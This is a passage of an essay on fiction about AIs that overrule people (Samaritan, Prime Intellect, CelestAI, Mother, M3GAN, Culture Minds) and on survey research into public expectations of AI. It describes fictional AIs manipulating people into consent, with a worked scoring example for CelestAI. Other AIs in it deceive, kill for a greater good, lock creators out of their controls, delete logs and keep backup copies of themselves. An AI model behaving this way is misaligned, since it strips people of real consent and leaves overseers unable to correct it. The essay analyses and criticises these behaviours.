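Samaritan has better evidence than VIKI, because a day without crime shows that it can keep its promise, but the next day shows that it will bargain with people's safety. It also goes beyond preventing crime. It rigs an election for governor, and at the end of the fourth season it has many people killed because it considers them disruptive. Greer calls this improving society, but nobody has told Samaritan what a good society is, and by then nobody could correct it if it were wrong.

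### The congressman in "Death Benefit"

Before Samaritan takes over, Finch's side has a chance to use the greater-good argument against it. In "Death Benefit" (2014), the Machine sends the number of a congressman, Roger McCourt. The team assume he is in danger and protect him, until they learn that he is helping Decima get the surveillance feeds. Because nobody else seems to be planning to kill him, they begin to suspect the Machine has sent them to do it.

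The Machine cannot say whether McCourt should be killed, because Finch designed it to give only a number. He did this to leave decisions to people, but here it also leaves them unable to ask what the Machine wants or why. The inference that it wants him dead is plausible, but his number could have meant something else, and killing him could not be undone.

Shaw is ready to shoot McCourt, and Reese takes the idea seriously, but Finch refuses. He built the Machine to save lives, and if it is now asking for murder, he wants nothing more to do with it. They leave McCourt alive, Samaritan gets a trial run in New York, and Finch walks out on the team.

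The case for killing McCourt is far better than VIKI's case for her curfew, because the threat is specific and the victim is one man who is knowingly helping to bring it about, unlike the healthy patient on the doctor's table. Finch's refusal looks worse in hindsight, since Samaritan goes on to kill many people, including some of his friends. Even so, killing McCourt might have achieved very little, because Greer had also been secretly creating a terrorist group to frighten officials into accepting Samaritan. Finch did not know this. He refused because he thought the team had no right to kill McCourt, whether or not it would work.

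### The chess lesson in "If-Then-Else"

The episode "If-Then-Else" (2015) explains where the Machine got its scruples, if it has any. Samaritan has attacked the stock exchange, and Finch's team are trapped in the building while trying to prevent a financial collapse. The Machine has a few seconds to find them a way out. It simulates a series of plans, and the audience sees members of the team die in some that the Machine then discards.

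Between the simulations, the episode flashes back to Finch teaching the Machine to play chess. It learns quickly that a good player gives up pieces to win. Finch tells it that he doesn't much like the game, which comes from an age when people thought kings were worth more than pawns. He says that nobody is worth more than anybody else, that people are not pieces to sacrifice, and that anyone who looks at the world as a chess game deserves to lose.

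Finch teaches two lessons here. The first is that nobody is worth more than anybody else, and VIKI could agree with it. A utilitarian counts each person equally, which is why five patients outweigh one. Only the second lesson, that people are not there to be sacrificed, rules out the actions of the doctor and VIKI and the killing of McCourt. A machine that learned only the first would be fairer than Samaritan but just as dangerous.

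The Machine still has to choose between plans that put people at risk, so it cannot follow Finch's lesson by refusing to calculate. It chooses one that gives the team a small chance. Shaw arrives to help, but they can escape by lift only if somebody crosses the room under fire to press a button. She presses it, and Samaritan's agents shoot her as the doors close. A later episode reveals that she is alive and a prisoner.

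Shaw knowingly gives herself up for four others, like a piece sacrificed in chess, and nobody orders her to do it. Samaritan's victims do not know that they are being sacrificed. A machine that looks only at totals cannot tell the difference, because the total is the same either way.

Finch does not entirely follow his own lesson. In the final episodes he releases a computer virus to destroy Samaritan, knowing it will damage networks around the world and may destroy the Machine as well. He hesitates for a long time and is willing to die in the attempt, but he asks nobody outside his small circle. He may well be right, but he is also deciding for the greater good, on behalf of billions of people who never hear about it.

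### The judge in *Mercy*

In Timur Bekmambetov's film *Mercy* (2026), a detective accused of murdering his wife is tried by an AI judge, a system he had championed. He has 90 minutes to prove his innocence, whereas an ordinary court would require proof of his guilt, and he will be executed if he fails. Unlike Samaritan's victims, he can answer the machine, but he cannot refuse to be tried by it.

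VIKI might defend such a court. If it executed 100 people, each 95 per cent certain to be guilty, on average five of them would be innocent. If fear of the court prevented six murders, she would count a net gain of one life. The detective supported the system when other people were in the chair, but he now spends an hour and a half there himself, in the position of one of the five.

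## Prime Intellect and CelestAI: satisfying people's wishes

VIKI and Samaritan overrule what people want. In two works that their authors put online for free, a machine gives people almost everything they ask for, but they still lose the power to refuse it. Roger Williams, a programmer in New Orleans, wrote *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994 and published it in 2002. *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), by a writer who uses the name Iceman, is fan fiction about the cartoon *My Little Pony*. Williams's machine, Prime Intellect, builds a new world for people without asking whether they want it, while Iceman's CelestAI has to ask everybody and so tries to influence their answers.

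### Three rules about permission

In Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a computer scientist called Lawrence builds talking computers bound by Asimov's Three Laws. A chip company pays for the largest, Prime Intellect, and supplies chips that signal to each other faster than light. After a man fires a rifle in a television studio, Prime Intellect refuses to appear on stage with Lawrence, even when he orders it to. Lawrence is annoyed but pleased that the First Law has overridden the Second, as he intended.

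When the company threatens to close the project, Prime Intellect studies the physics of its own chips and discovers how to move or alter any matter. It teleports a general to another building. Lawrence then tries to add three rules about permission.

The first restriction forbids Prime Intellect to move or alter people without their permission, and the second forbids it to read their minds. It accepts both. It rejects the third, which would forbid it to use any technology on people's surroundings without their permission, because this conflicts with something the First Law is already making it do. Lawrence then remembers that there is a hospital nearby, which suggests that the machine is already helping the patients there.

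In the hospital, Caroline Hubert, who is 106 and full of tumours, has just received a fatal dose of morphine. Her nurse has been stealing her painkillers for years, so her chart records a tolerance she does not have. Prime Intellect squeezes her heart until it beats by itself, then removes the morphine and, after that, the tumours. It does all this without the permission that Lawrence's first rule requires. But Lawrence ranked acting without permission as a lesser offence than causing a death, and the machine evidently thinks that letting Caroline die would be worse too.

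Few people would object so far, since doctors also revive unconscious patients without asking. But Prime Intellect needs more computing power to keep Caroline alive, so it copies its circuits into some spare silicon. It reads a medical encyclopaedia and learns that her underlying problem is old age, which will kill everybody else too. It also replaces every radioactive atom on Earth with a harmless one, which puts an end to nuclear weapons. The general complains that Prime Intellect makes Colossus look like a pocket calculator. Lawrence could have tried the circuit breakers in the basement while they might still have worked, but he could not bring himself to kill what he had made.

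### Caroline's contract

Prime Intellect then rebuilds the universe as information, keeping only what matters to people. According to *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a page on the fan-written guide TV Tropes, it does this to keep people from harm. After this event, which the characters call the Change, nobody dies and people can have whatever they ask for. Lawrence insists that the machine acted against his wishes. It has locked him out of its controls, so he can watch its reasoning but not correct it.

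Caroline, now young and healthy, resents all of it. She becomes a Death Jockey, someone who seeks out painful deaths for sport. Death Jockeys make a contract with Prime Intellect that stops it from rescuing them until the instant of death, when it restores them. Caroline can order any amount of pain, but she cannot order Prime Intellect to let her stay dead, because the First Law takes priority over her orders.

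This exposes the flaw in Lawrence's design. The First Law treats death as the worst possible harm and gives no weight to what people lose when nothing can go wrong for them. Caroline tells the machine that a human being needs something to fight, resist or work for, and that people now only mark time. Williamson's humanoids had the same flaw, but they banned dangerous games, while Prime Intellect lets Caroline play them and removes the stakes.

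The contract raises a second problem, because Caroline may change her mind halfway through a torture she asked for. Williams has Prime Intellect decide such cases by dividing the harm of acting by the harm of not acting, and it must act when the ratio falls below 1. At first the ratio for interrupting a contract was 1.12, so Prime Intellect judged a rescue 12 per cent more harmful than letting the torture continue.

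Caroline then took revenge on the nurse who had stolen her painkillers. Although she never forgave Prime Intellect for saving her without asking, she tricked the nurse into a contract with no time limit, which drove the nurse insane. The ratio fell to 0.99 and did not rise again, to 1.06, until contracts had to include a time limit.

### Talking the machine into collapse

Almost 600 years after the Change, Caroline confronts Lawrence on his private planet and accuses him of murdering hundreds of inhabited worlds. Prime Intellect had shut down about 400 of them because the aliens living there fell outside Lawrence's definition of "human" and might one day have threatened people. Lawrence admits that he has failed and that he cannot persuade the machine to restart the worlds.

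He can, however, display the ratio for reversing the Change. It has fallen from 37 to 4.6, partly because Prime Intellect is no longer sure who counts as human. Some people have become animals or given up bodies altogether. Others have ordered it to stimulate their brain cells one by one until they found a pleasure so complete that they never do anything else. If they are no longer human, Prime Intellect has in effect let them die.

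Caroline starts to argue with Prime Intellect. She says she has not been human since the Change, and the ratio drops to 3.8. She then says that nobody escapes the pleasure trap and that, given eternity, everybody will fall into it, so the Change will cause far more death than it prevents. The ratio settles at 1.12. Lawrence says he agrees with her, and the ratio drops to 1.002. He then asks the machine to start stimulating his own brain, and the ratio falls to 0.999. Prime Intellect now has to reverse the Change but lacks the resources, and its world collapses.

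Caroline's argument is weaker than its effect suggests. Everyone alive at the time of the Change would otherwise have died within about a century, so even if they are all lost in the end, it has given them hundreds of extra years. Her prediction also assumes that the danger never decreases. If one person in 1,000 fell into the trap every century, about 63 per cent would be gone after 1,000 centuries and practically everyone after 10,000. But the people who lasted that long might be the ones who could resist it, in which case the rate would drop and some would never fall.

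Caroline also decides for everyone else. Lawrence warns her that the machine will probably lock up forever, but she goes ahead without consulting the people who live in it or giving them a chance to refuse. She justifies this by appealing to the greater good. The First Law helped put her in that position, because if Prime Intellect had been able to let her die, she would not have needed to end everyone's world to escape it.

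### Two readings of the last chapter

By the last chapter, the collapse has made Caroline mortal again but ended almost everyone else's life. She and Lawrence wake up naked and young on an Earth with no other people and nothing man-made. They walk to the Ozarks and have children. Lawrence dies 42 years after the collapse. Caroline dies 73 years after it, having told her eldest daughter the story and sworn her to secrecy.

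In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams suggests that the wilderness may not be real. If the couple woke up in the machine's world again in an unwritten ninth chapter, their years of hardship would be Prime Intellect's new way of keeping people happy. It would have learned that it cannot rely entirely on what people think they need. Williams expects that Caroline would be furious, and mentions "a controlled forgetting" as a possible next step. In *So what happend to the Transmigration*, he says he outlined a sequel that starts with everybody waking up in the machine's world.

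On the first reading, Caroline defeats a machine that would not let her refuse its protection. On the second, Prime Intellect has only made her feel that she refused it. The second reading is more disturbing because Prime Intellect used to tell people where they were, and now it is deceiving Caroline about where she is.

### How CelestAI gets to yes

Iceman announced *Friendship Is Optimal* on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, as a story about an optimiser, and thanked the forum's members for helping to edit it. In the story, according to TV Tropes, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online *My Little Pony* game from a studio run by Hanna, a leading AI expert. She builds CelestAI, an artificial version of the cartoon's ruler, Princess Celestia, and gives it one drive, to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI can do this best by uploading people,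 which means moving their minds permanently into the game, but it is allowed to upload only those who agree.

CelestAI understands human psychology and thinks far faster than anyone it talks to. A player called David has had little success with dating, and CelestAI builds its offer around that. It can persuade him without saying anything false by selecting the facts about life in the game that will move him, while he knows very little about what it wants or what it has decided not to mention.

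According to TV Tropes, CelestAI gains enough influence over the outside world to arrange events so that almost anyone, however reluctant at first, would agree to upload. The site cites its manipulation of a character called Lars. A person in that position may weigh the offer sensibly but still be choosing among options that CelestAI has selected.

Finally, staying gets worse as more people leave for the game, because civilisation slowly collapses around those who remain. Much of this could happen without any trickery. Suppose one of ten neighbours wants to upload and the other nine would prefer everyone to stay. The second will follow if one neighbour has gone, the third if two have gone, and so on. All ten end up in the game, although nine of them didn't want this and CelestAI would have needed to persuade only the first.

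The rule does protect people from force. TV Tropes' *Friendship Is Optimal* pages describe *Always Say No*, a sequel by another fan, Defoloce, in which a former soldier named Greg keeps refusing to upload even after civilisation has all but collapsed. Colossus would have shot him, but CelestAI puts him to work reaching other people who are ready to upload. Still, Greg can refuse only the upload, and he had no say in the collapse.

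### A yes as something to produce

The imaginary machine discussed earlier, which minimised war deaths, would have had to abandon its occupation if its designers had required consent. CelestAI's designer did require consent, and people still lose control. The reason is easiest to see by writing down what such a machine maximises.

Let *G* be the machine's score for a person inside the game. For each plan *a* that it could follow, let *p*(*a*) be the chance that the person says yes, and *S*(*a*) the score if the person says no and stays outside. The machine picks the plan with the highest expected score:

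*p*(*a*) × *G* + (1 − *p*(*a*)) × *S*(*a*)

The consent rule stops the machine from collecting *G* when someone refuses, but it doesn't limit *a*, which includes everything the machine says and does before it asks. As long as *G* is larger than *S*(*a*), the machine gains by making people more likely to agree. It will even make life outside worse if the gain from the additional people who agree outweighs the misery of those who still refuse.

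For example, a woman in a small town would probably turn the offer down if she knew all about it. The machine scores her at 100 inside the game and 40 in the town as it is now. It has three plans.

| Plan | Chance of yes | Score if she refuses | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her everything and leave the town alone | 10% | 40 | 46 |
| Build the offer around her loneliness and omit the drawbacks | 50% | 40 | 70 |
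| Do the same, and also get her friends to leave and the clinic to close | 95% | 10 | 95.5 |

The machine chooses the third plan. It feels no hostility towards her, and it would not upload her if she kept refusing. It has no reason to prefer the answer she would have given in the first case, because its rule treats every yes as equally good. The machine has improved its score by keeping her ignorant and making refusal unbearable, so her yes no longer amounts to consent.

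One fix is to count a yes only if she would also have given it under the first plan. The tailored offer then scores 46, the same as honesty, because it wins no extra yeses that count. Emptying the town scores only 19, because 90 per cent of the time she must stay there and be miserable. The machine now has good reason to leave the clinic open. But somebody has to judge what she would have said, and the machine, which is probably the best judge available, scores higher if it guesses yes.

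CelestAI's methods differ from ordinary persuasion, although a defender could point out that people try to influence each other's answers all the time. A surgeon who explains an operation well also raises the chance that the patient will agree, but a good surgeon wants the patient to refuse if the operation is wrong for her, and isn't allowed to close the other hospitals. The score of 100 is also the machine's own estimate. If it is wrong about how much the person would enjoy being a pony, her refusal is the best evidence it could have, and the third plan destroys that evidence.

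### Utopia or horror

Readers interested in AI took both stories seriously. A reviewer in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* called Williams's novel flawed but very creative, and ranked it among the more important works of fiction about the singularity, the moment when a machine smarter than people transforms the world. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has it on his list of recommended books.

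Williams reports that Prime Intellect is badly engineered by the standards of people who study the singularity, because its goals concern people's immediate desires and it has no broader ethical aims to check them against. He agrees, and blames Lawrence for letting the machine get out of control when Lawrence might have stopped it. But he finds these theorists unconvincing about what people would do after the singularity. He had sat in casinos with card counters so skilled that winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour bored them. Their boredom makes Caroline's complaint believable, though a gambler can go home and find something else to do.

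Readers of Iceman's story disagree about whether it ends well. According to TV Tropes, the story is supposed to be cosmic horror, not wish-fulfilment, and some readers needed to have this explained. Iceman may well have intended horror, but that does not prove that readers who would happily move to Equestria are mistaken.

Readers disagree about the ending partly because they compare it with different things. *Friendship is Optimal*, a commentary on a forum for the science-fiction setting Eldraeverse, points out that other groups in the story are also trying to build self-improving AI. Compared with what those projects might have produced, it considers humanity absurdly lucky, since most people go on existing as recognisable minds with their values satisfied. It still asks for tighter rules on consent. Readers can agree on what happens and still call the ending good compared with extinction,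 or terrible compared with what a machine that asked honestly for consent would have done.

They may also disagree about whether happiness makes up for the way people came to it. It seems fussy to complain that CelestAI exploited David's loneliness if he is then content for thousands of years. But CelestAI would have pressed him just as hard if the game had not suited him, so he was lucky, and his contentment doesn't assure the next person it approaches of the same result.

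*Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), a post on the site that hosts the story, raises a different objection, that nothing anyone has built resembles CelestAI. It argues that existing systems are not agents and have no utility function of the kind the story assumes, a formula that scores every outcome. The claim about agents looks weak now that companies sell systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The claim about utility functions has held up better. The problem with consent doesn't depend on either claim, because a sales team that earns a commission on each signature has the same incentive on a smaller scale.

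The treatment of aliens is the hardest part of either story for an admirer to defend. CelestAI harvests the resources of other planets, and TV Tropes raises the question of what those with intelligent life had to endure. Prime Intellect switches off the 400 alien worlds as a precaution. Both machines serve only humans, so neither has any reason to seek the aliens' consent.

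## Mother, M3GAN and "Cat Pictures Please": care for particular people

CelestAI studies David's loneliness, but it would do the same for anybody. Some more recent machines look after a particular person, such as a girl the machine has raised or a woman who posts good photographs of her cats. Their affection makes them easier to like than VIKI but harder to judge, because audiences readily assume a caring machine does good and has permission to act.

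Care here means wanting someone's life to go well for that person's own sake. Good results mean the person ends up better off, and permission means consent in the sense used so far. People often have some of these without the others. A bored dentist may do excellent work on a patient who agreed to it. A devoted grandfather may give a peanut biscuit to a child with an allergy. A woman who secretly pours away her father's whisky may love him and add ten years to his life, but he hasn't agreed.

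### What Daughter learns, and when

In Grant Sputore's film *I Am Mother* (2019), a robot in a sealed bunker grows a girl from an embryo after an extinction event and raises her alone. The girl, known only as Daughter, calls the robot Mother. Mother shows her a vault of embryos yet to be grown and tells her that the world outside is contaminated. As a teenager, Daughter studies moral problems for an exam. One is about a doctor who could save several patients with another person's organs, much like the case Grau uses against VIKI.

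Daughter learns the truth gradually, partly from a wounded woman who also lies to her. The woman arrives at the airlock and says that there is no contamination, that robots hunt people, and that she survived by hiding with others in a mine. Daughter finds that the bullet in the woman's hip did not come from the woman's own gun. She also discovers that she is Mother's third child, and that Mother killed the second for failing the exam that Daughter has just passed. An attentive viewer may already suspect that there were earlier children, because a caption puts the extinction 13,867 days, or about 38 years, in the past, and Daughter is far younger.

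Daughter escapes with the woman into a wasteland full of robots. The woman then admits that she left the mine years ago and that nobody else is alive. Daughter goes back to the bunker, where Mother persuades her to put down her weapon and lets her hold her newborn brother. Mother explains that she is the intelligence controlling all the robots and started the extinction because humanity would have destroyed itself unless someone raised it with better principles.

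That is the greater-good argument again, but Mother's patience with Daughter looks like affection. The second child makes that harder to believe, because Mother presumably fed and taught that child too, and a parent who cared about the child for its own sake would have let it retake the exam. Mother seems to care about producing a certain kind of person, and Daughter happens to be one. Mother may instead have loved the second child and killed it anyway for the sake of everyone still in the vault, in which case her care was sincere but did not protect the child.

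### Whether Daughter's last choice is free

Daughter asks Mother to leave her brother and the other embryos to her. Mother agrees, and Daughter shoots the robot's body. A machine finally appears to have left because a human told it to.

By this point Daughter knows most of what matters, which is more than David knew about CelestAI. But Mother has left her with poor alternatives. Mother killed everyone else who might have helped her except one dishonest stranger outside, and the baby inside will die without care. Destroying the body also barely harms Mother, who still runs every other robot on the planet.

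Mother then tracks down the woman and tells her that she was allowed to live only because it served Mother's plans. This suggests that the woman's arrival, and perhaps the escape and return, were part of Daughter's exam. If so, Daughter passed by demanding to take over, which is what Mother had raised her to do.

Daughter is free to do what Mother hoped for, but the film doesn't show whether Mother would have let her leave for good or raise the embryos on principles that Mother disliked. The second child's death makes it hard to believe that Mother would have allowed either.

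Mother has one advantage over VIKI, who also treats people as children: Mother plans for them to grow up. All parents shape the values of the people who will replace them, and most are pleased when their children turn out as they had hoped. But unlike ordinary parents, Mother first removed every other adult who could have told the child something different.

### M3GAN's instructions

Gerard Johnstone's film *M3GAN* (2022) begins with a car crash that kills the parents of eight-year-old Cady. She goes to live with her aunt Gemma, who designs robots for a toy company and has little idea how to comfort her. Gemma finishes a child-sized android called M3GAN, which she has been developing in secret. She pairs it with Cady and tells it to protect her from physical and emotional harm.

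The order resembles Asimov's First Law but protects only Cady. It covers emotional harm, so it applies to almost anything that upsets a grieving child. M3GAN kills a neighbour's dog after it attacks Cady. She tears off a bully's ear and chases him into the path of a car. When the neighbour, Celia, makes trouble about the missing dog, M3GAN kills her with a nail gun and insecticide.

M3GAN's response stays as severe even as the danger to Cady shrinks each time. The dog had bitten and the boy was cruel, but Celia was mostly a nuisance. If Celia's shouting causes Cady even a little distress and Celia's life counts for nothing, M3GAN's goal is better served by killing her than by tolerating her, provided nobody finds out. Gemma checks M3GAN's video logs and finds them corrupted or deleted.

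M3GAN does badly even if judged only by Cady's welfare. Cady becomes so attached to the doll that she slaps her aunt, Gemma, when separated from it. Gemma tells her that M3GAN only distracts her from her loss and can't help her cope with it. A protector that removes every painful feeling also prevents a child from recovering, which is close to what Williamson's humanoids did to whole households.

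Cady, who was eight, didn't know about the killings and so couldn't have consented to them. Even before M3GAN hurt anyone, Gemma had been careless about consent when she tested the unfinished M3GAN on Cady, her bereaved niece, partly to impress her employer.

M3GAN's behaviour then stops matching her instructions. She kills Gemma's boss and his assistant, who pose no threat to Cady, and tries to get rid of Gemma to become Cady's only carer, although the girl would then lose a parent for the second time. When Cady takes her aunt's side, M3GAN announces that she is now her own primary user and attacks the child she was supposed to protect.

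A cold optimiser would have kept its original goal, for the reasons Bostrom gave. A short circuit after the dog's attack partly explains M3GAN's change, since it leaves her acting more independently. She is more believable as a jealous guardian than as a calculating one. At first she harms others on Cady's behalf, but by the end she cares about Cady's wishes only while Cady prefers her to everyone else.

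### The doll's change of heart

In *M3GAN 2.0* (2025), M3GAN has survived as a backup in Gemma's smart home. She offers to help stop AMELIA, a military android built from her design, in exchange for a new body. Gemma puts her into a small, harmless robot until she can prove herself. M3GAN tells Cady that she regrets what she did, and Cady asks her to help because it is right and not because of her programming. M3GAN eventually destroys her own body with an electromagnetic pulse to stop AMELIA.

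The first film attributes M3GAN's behaviour to an order that was too narrow, and then to possessiveness. The sequel credits her with a conscience. Both accounts could be true if she had spent two years thinking about her crimes, but her old instructions would explain nearly everything she does in the sequel. AMELIA threatens everybody, including Cady, so a machine that cared only about Cady would still oppose AMELIA, and would apologise if doing so might get it a body.

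M3GAN's sacrifice is weaker evidence of her reform because she had left another copy of herself on Gemma's computer, so she loses only a body and perhaps some recent memories. Jason Blum, one of the producers, gave a more practical explanation for the change after the sequel took about $39 million, compared with $182 million for the first film. He said they had all thought they could do anything to the character, including "turn her from a bad guy into a good guy".

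M3GAN is still casual about permission. She has built and stocked a bunker without telling Gemma, and she copies herself into Gemma's computer without asking. She also enters an implant in Gemma's head, but there she has a good excuse. The implant belongs to Christian, a campaigner who wants AI under complete human control and has ordered his people to install it so that he can enslave Gemma. M3GAN uses it to free her. A rescuer can't be expected to get consent during a kidnapping, but M3GAN could have asked about the bunker and the backup.

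### A search engine that likes cats

The narrator of Naomi Kritzer's story "Cat Pictures Please" (2015) is a search engine that has become conscious without its makers noticing. In the opening, which appears in StoryBundle's *Cat Pictures Please and Other Stories*, it wants to be helpful and looks for guidance in existing moral codes. It tries the Ten Commandments but finds that most don't apply to it. For example, it doesn't envy anyone their cat because it only wants pictures of the cat. According to Writing Atlas' summary of the whole story, *Cat Pictures Please*, the narrator decides that religious codes are mainly for beings with bodies, and notices that people don't follow them anyway.

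The rules that bind doctors and priests would suit the search engine better. As Diabolical Plots' *Hugo Short Story Review* observes, it knows things that people will not share with each other, and those professions have long had rules about what to do with such knowledge. The narrator prefers Bruce Sterling's story "Maneki Neko" (1998), in which a kindly AI directs people to do each other favours. It likes the story because everybody does what the AI tells them, and the narrator calls that "wish-fulfillment fiction".

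The narrator of "Cat Pictures Please" begins with Stacy, who is depressed, has a bad job and posts a lot of cat photographs. It shows her vacancies and makes sure that suitable employers see her CV, and she finds work she enjoys. She repeatedly ignores its advertisements for mental health services, so it turns to her best friend, and Stacy then agrees to try therapy. Stacy doesn't know the narrator exists, so ignoring the advertisements is almost the only way she can refuse its help, and it gets round that refusal. The narrator means well, but it uses a method CelestAI also used, which is to influence people through those around them.

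Bob's case is riskier. He is a married gay pastor who preaches against homosexuality and looks for men online. Articles about coming out have no effect on him, so the narrator tries to arrange a meeting with a man who will recognise him. It cannot see what happens there, grows impatient and moves on to someone else. Months later it finds that the man encouraged Bob to come out, that Bob's wife has left him, and that he is living happily in Iowa with a boyfriend and the cat.

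The narrator is encouraged by this, but the result depended on the kindness of a stranger. If there was a one in four chance that the man would blackmail Bob or expose him to his congregation, the narrator risked Bob's marriage and livelihood at those odds without asking him. Bob may well be glad that it did. His wife, who had been searching the internet for why her husband didn't like sex, also had a large stake in the meeting.

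Bethany resists every kind of help. She ignores the same advertisements for mental health services and runs up debts, and when the narrator helps her raise $300 online, she spends it on shoes that hurt her feet. The baffled narrator gives up trying to help people until it hears about Bob. Its failure with Bethany reflects better on its character than its success with Stacy, because it accepts that Bethany can go on making a mess of her life. A cold optimiser would have blocked her card or frightened her into therapy.

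At the end of "Cat Pictures Please", the AI sets up a dating site that requires users to submit cat pictures. The users have at least asked to be matched, though they don't know who is matching them.

### An app that people join

People also ask for help in *Better Living Through Algorithms* (Kritzer, 2023), a later story about an AI that runs a lifestyle app, Abelique. The story follows Linnea, an office worker who signs up because her boss, Keith, keeps pressing her to. The app sees through her dutiful answers about productivity and asks her to fill in the form again for her own benefit. It promises to keep her use of it private and offers her a report to forward to Keith that will make her look like "an obedient little worker bee". She says she once wanted to learn to draw.

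Volunteers call to wake her up. The app plans her meals, tells her to take the bus, and has her buy pencils with the money she saves on parking. She posts her drawings on the app's discussion board for artists, although everyone else's work seems far better to her. After a free month, she agrees to pay for the app by letting it round up her purchases. When some users lose their jobs for going home on time, the app pays their bills until they find work.

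Linnea agrees to each of these things, but she doesn't know who is behind them. Her friend Margo, a journalist, finds out that a university laboratory built the AI, gave it the goal of making people happier and watched what happened. The users had accepted advice about breakfast and bedtimes without knowing they were in an experiment. A former student on the project says that the researchers only ever compared one good thing with another, which is reassuring about the results but doesn't answer users who would have liked to know about the experiment.

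Many people might have agreed anyway, since interest in the app rises again after Margo's articles. But Linnea finds that the app loses some of its magic once she knows how it works, which gives researchers a reason to keep quiet even when they have nothing shameful to hide.

Linnea can leave the app easily. Spammers and salesmen start using it, she stops answering her wake-up calls, and the app asks less of her as she uses it less. She goes back to watching reality television in the evenings, which a paternalist would take as proof that the app should have made her stay. Then Kristin, an artist she met through the app, invites her to paint in the park. Linnea goes after checking that the app didn't prompt the invitation.

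Her decision is better evidence that drawing suits her than anything she said while the app prompted her every morning. Abelique deserves some of the credit, because when it looked likely to close, it had steered its users towards meeting in person. It had helped give her a friend and a hobby she could keep without it.

### Living under the Minds

Linnea can delete Abelique and still have a government run by people. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, from *Consider Phlebas* (1987) to *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), describe a civilisation whose citizens live almost entirely on ships and artificial worlds run by enormously intelligent computers called Minds. The Culture has no money and hardly any law, and its people live for centuries doing much as they please. Most are content with this, and many are fond of the Mind they live with.

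Besides being content, the Culture's people can vote on public questions, move elsewhere or leave the Culture altogether, and a large group that opposed its war with the Idirans broke away. The Minds could read anyone's thoughts, but their customs forbid it without permission. In *Excession* (1996), other ships shun a ship that reads minds without permission and give it an obscene nickname.

Horza, the main character of *Consider Phlebas*, fights for the Idirans, a people of religious conquerors, because he thinks the Culture's people have surrendered to their machines. His choice of allies doesn't help his case, but he is partly right. No citizen can check a Mind's reasoning, and people raised in such comfort have had little practice living without it. They have accepted the Minds much as people elsewhere accept the country they were born in. Their right to leave makes that acceptance mean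 more than the love Colossus expected, though few people give up a life of several centuries on principle.

The Minds are less scrupulous when they want something outside the Culture. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a bored champion called Gurgeh lets a drone help him cheat, and the drone's blackmail leads him to travel to a cruel empire where a complicated game decides who rules. He learns only after playing that the Minds sent him there to bring the empire down. The last page reveals that the drone who accompanied him was the blackmailer in disguise. The empire's victims are probably better off, but Gurgeh never agreed to help overthrow it.

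A similar plan fails in *Look to Windward* (2000), where the Culture secretly meddles in Chelgrian politics to end the caste system and sets off a civil war that kills billions. The Culture admits responsibility and is plainly ashamed. Its defenders can reply that such interventions nearly always succeed. Suppose that 99 of them save 100 million lives each and the hundredth kills five billion people. The net gain is still 4.9 billion lives, but the Chelgrians get none of the benefit, which is Rawls's complaint on a larger scale.

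The lower castes might well have welcomed the Culture's help, but the Culture could not have asked them openly without warning the rulers who oppressed them. This is a better excuse for secrecy than the search engine had with Stacy, who could have answered a message. However, only the Culture was in a position to assess this excuse, and its forecast for Chel was wrong.

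## Do these stories change what the public expects?

Audiences have watched fictional computers overrule people for more than fifty years, and they may plausibly have come to expect the same from real AI. Researchers have investigated this in several ways. Some ask people whether fiction influenced them, which works only if people know whether it did. Others compare people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little, which can reveal a link but not its cause. Experiments randomly assign people to receive a particular question, label or message, so a reliable difference between the groups must come from what they received.

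The surveys provide little evidence that science fiction has turned its audience against AI. The best evidence that the stories matter comes from interviews in Budapest, and it is more about what people can picture than what they believe.

### Asking people directly

In early 2023, Santos, Silva and colleagues (2023) asked 121 people how much science fiction had influenced their views of AI, on a scale from 1 to 5, for *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. Eight said it had not influenced them at all, 16 said it had influenced them extremely, and the other 97 chose a rating in between.

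The sample was far from typical. The researchers advertised on Reddit, including in its science fiction forums, and asked their own contacts when too few people replied. Forty-one respondents had doctorates. The scale also doesn't distinguish positive from negative influence, so someone frightened by HAL and someone charmed by R2-D2 could both have chosen 4. The influence had not made most of them pessimistic, since 71 of the 121 expected AI to have a positive effect on their lives.

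People may also remember where they got their first idea of AI without believing what they saw. One participant in *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a focus group study on AI in medicine, probably first came across AI in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films and took it to be "a fantasy world".

### What viewers of science fiction believe

For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues first held focus groups with students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin. They showed clips from *Terminator 2*, described Skynet and asked whether such disasters were a reasonable worry. Only one participant called a doomsday realistic, and that participant expected a machine "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another way" to destroy the world by accident, perhaps while optimising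 some product. This scenario is close to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser and quite unlike Skynet.

In spring 2020 the researchers surveyed 1,222 Americans, using quotas for age, education and gender. From a list of ten things AI might be able to do, 624 people (about half) chose replacing human jobs, and 228 (about 19 per cent) chose taking over the world. People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were not significantly more likely than others to choose taking over the world.

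The researchers found larger differences when they asked whether entertainment media depict AI realistically. The percentages below come from their counts and leave out people who neither agreed nor disagreed.

| Belief | Among those who think fiction realistic | Among those who do not |
|---|---|---|
| AI can take over the world | 24% (108 of 455) | 19% (33 of 175) |
| AI can replace human jobs | 54% (247 of 455) | 69% (120 of 175) |
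| AI can run surveillance on people | 45% (207 of 455) | 59% (104 of 175) |
| I could have an emotional relationship with an AI | 42% (153 of 361) | 15% (23 of 149) |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% (300 of 362) | 64% (77 of 121) |

The row about taking over the world is the most relevant to fictional tyrants, but its result is the weakest. Nader and colleagues report a p-value of .005, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about one in 200 surveys. The standard chi-square test on the table's counts gives about .19, or nearly one in five, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The published figure may come from a test that included the people with no view on realism.

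The other differences are harder to dismiss. People who thought fiction was realistic were more optimistic about AI and worried less about jobs and surveillance, which doesn't suggest that films have frightened anyone. The researchers suggest that killer robots and love affairs make good films, while economic and privacy problems get more attention in the news.

The beliefs may also explain the ratings. Someone who already thinks a computer could seize power has a good reason to call *The Terminator* realistic, whether or not the film influenced that belief.

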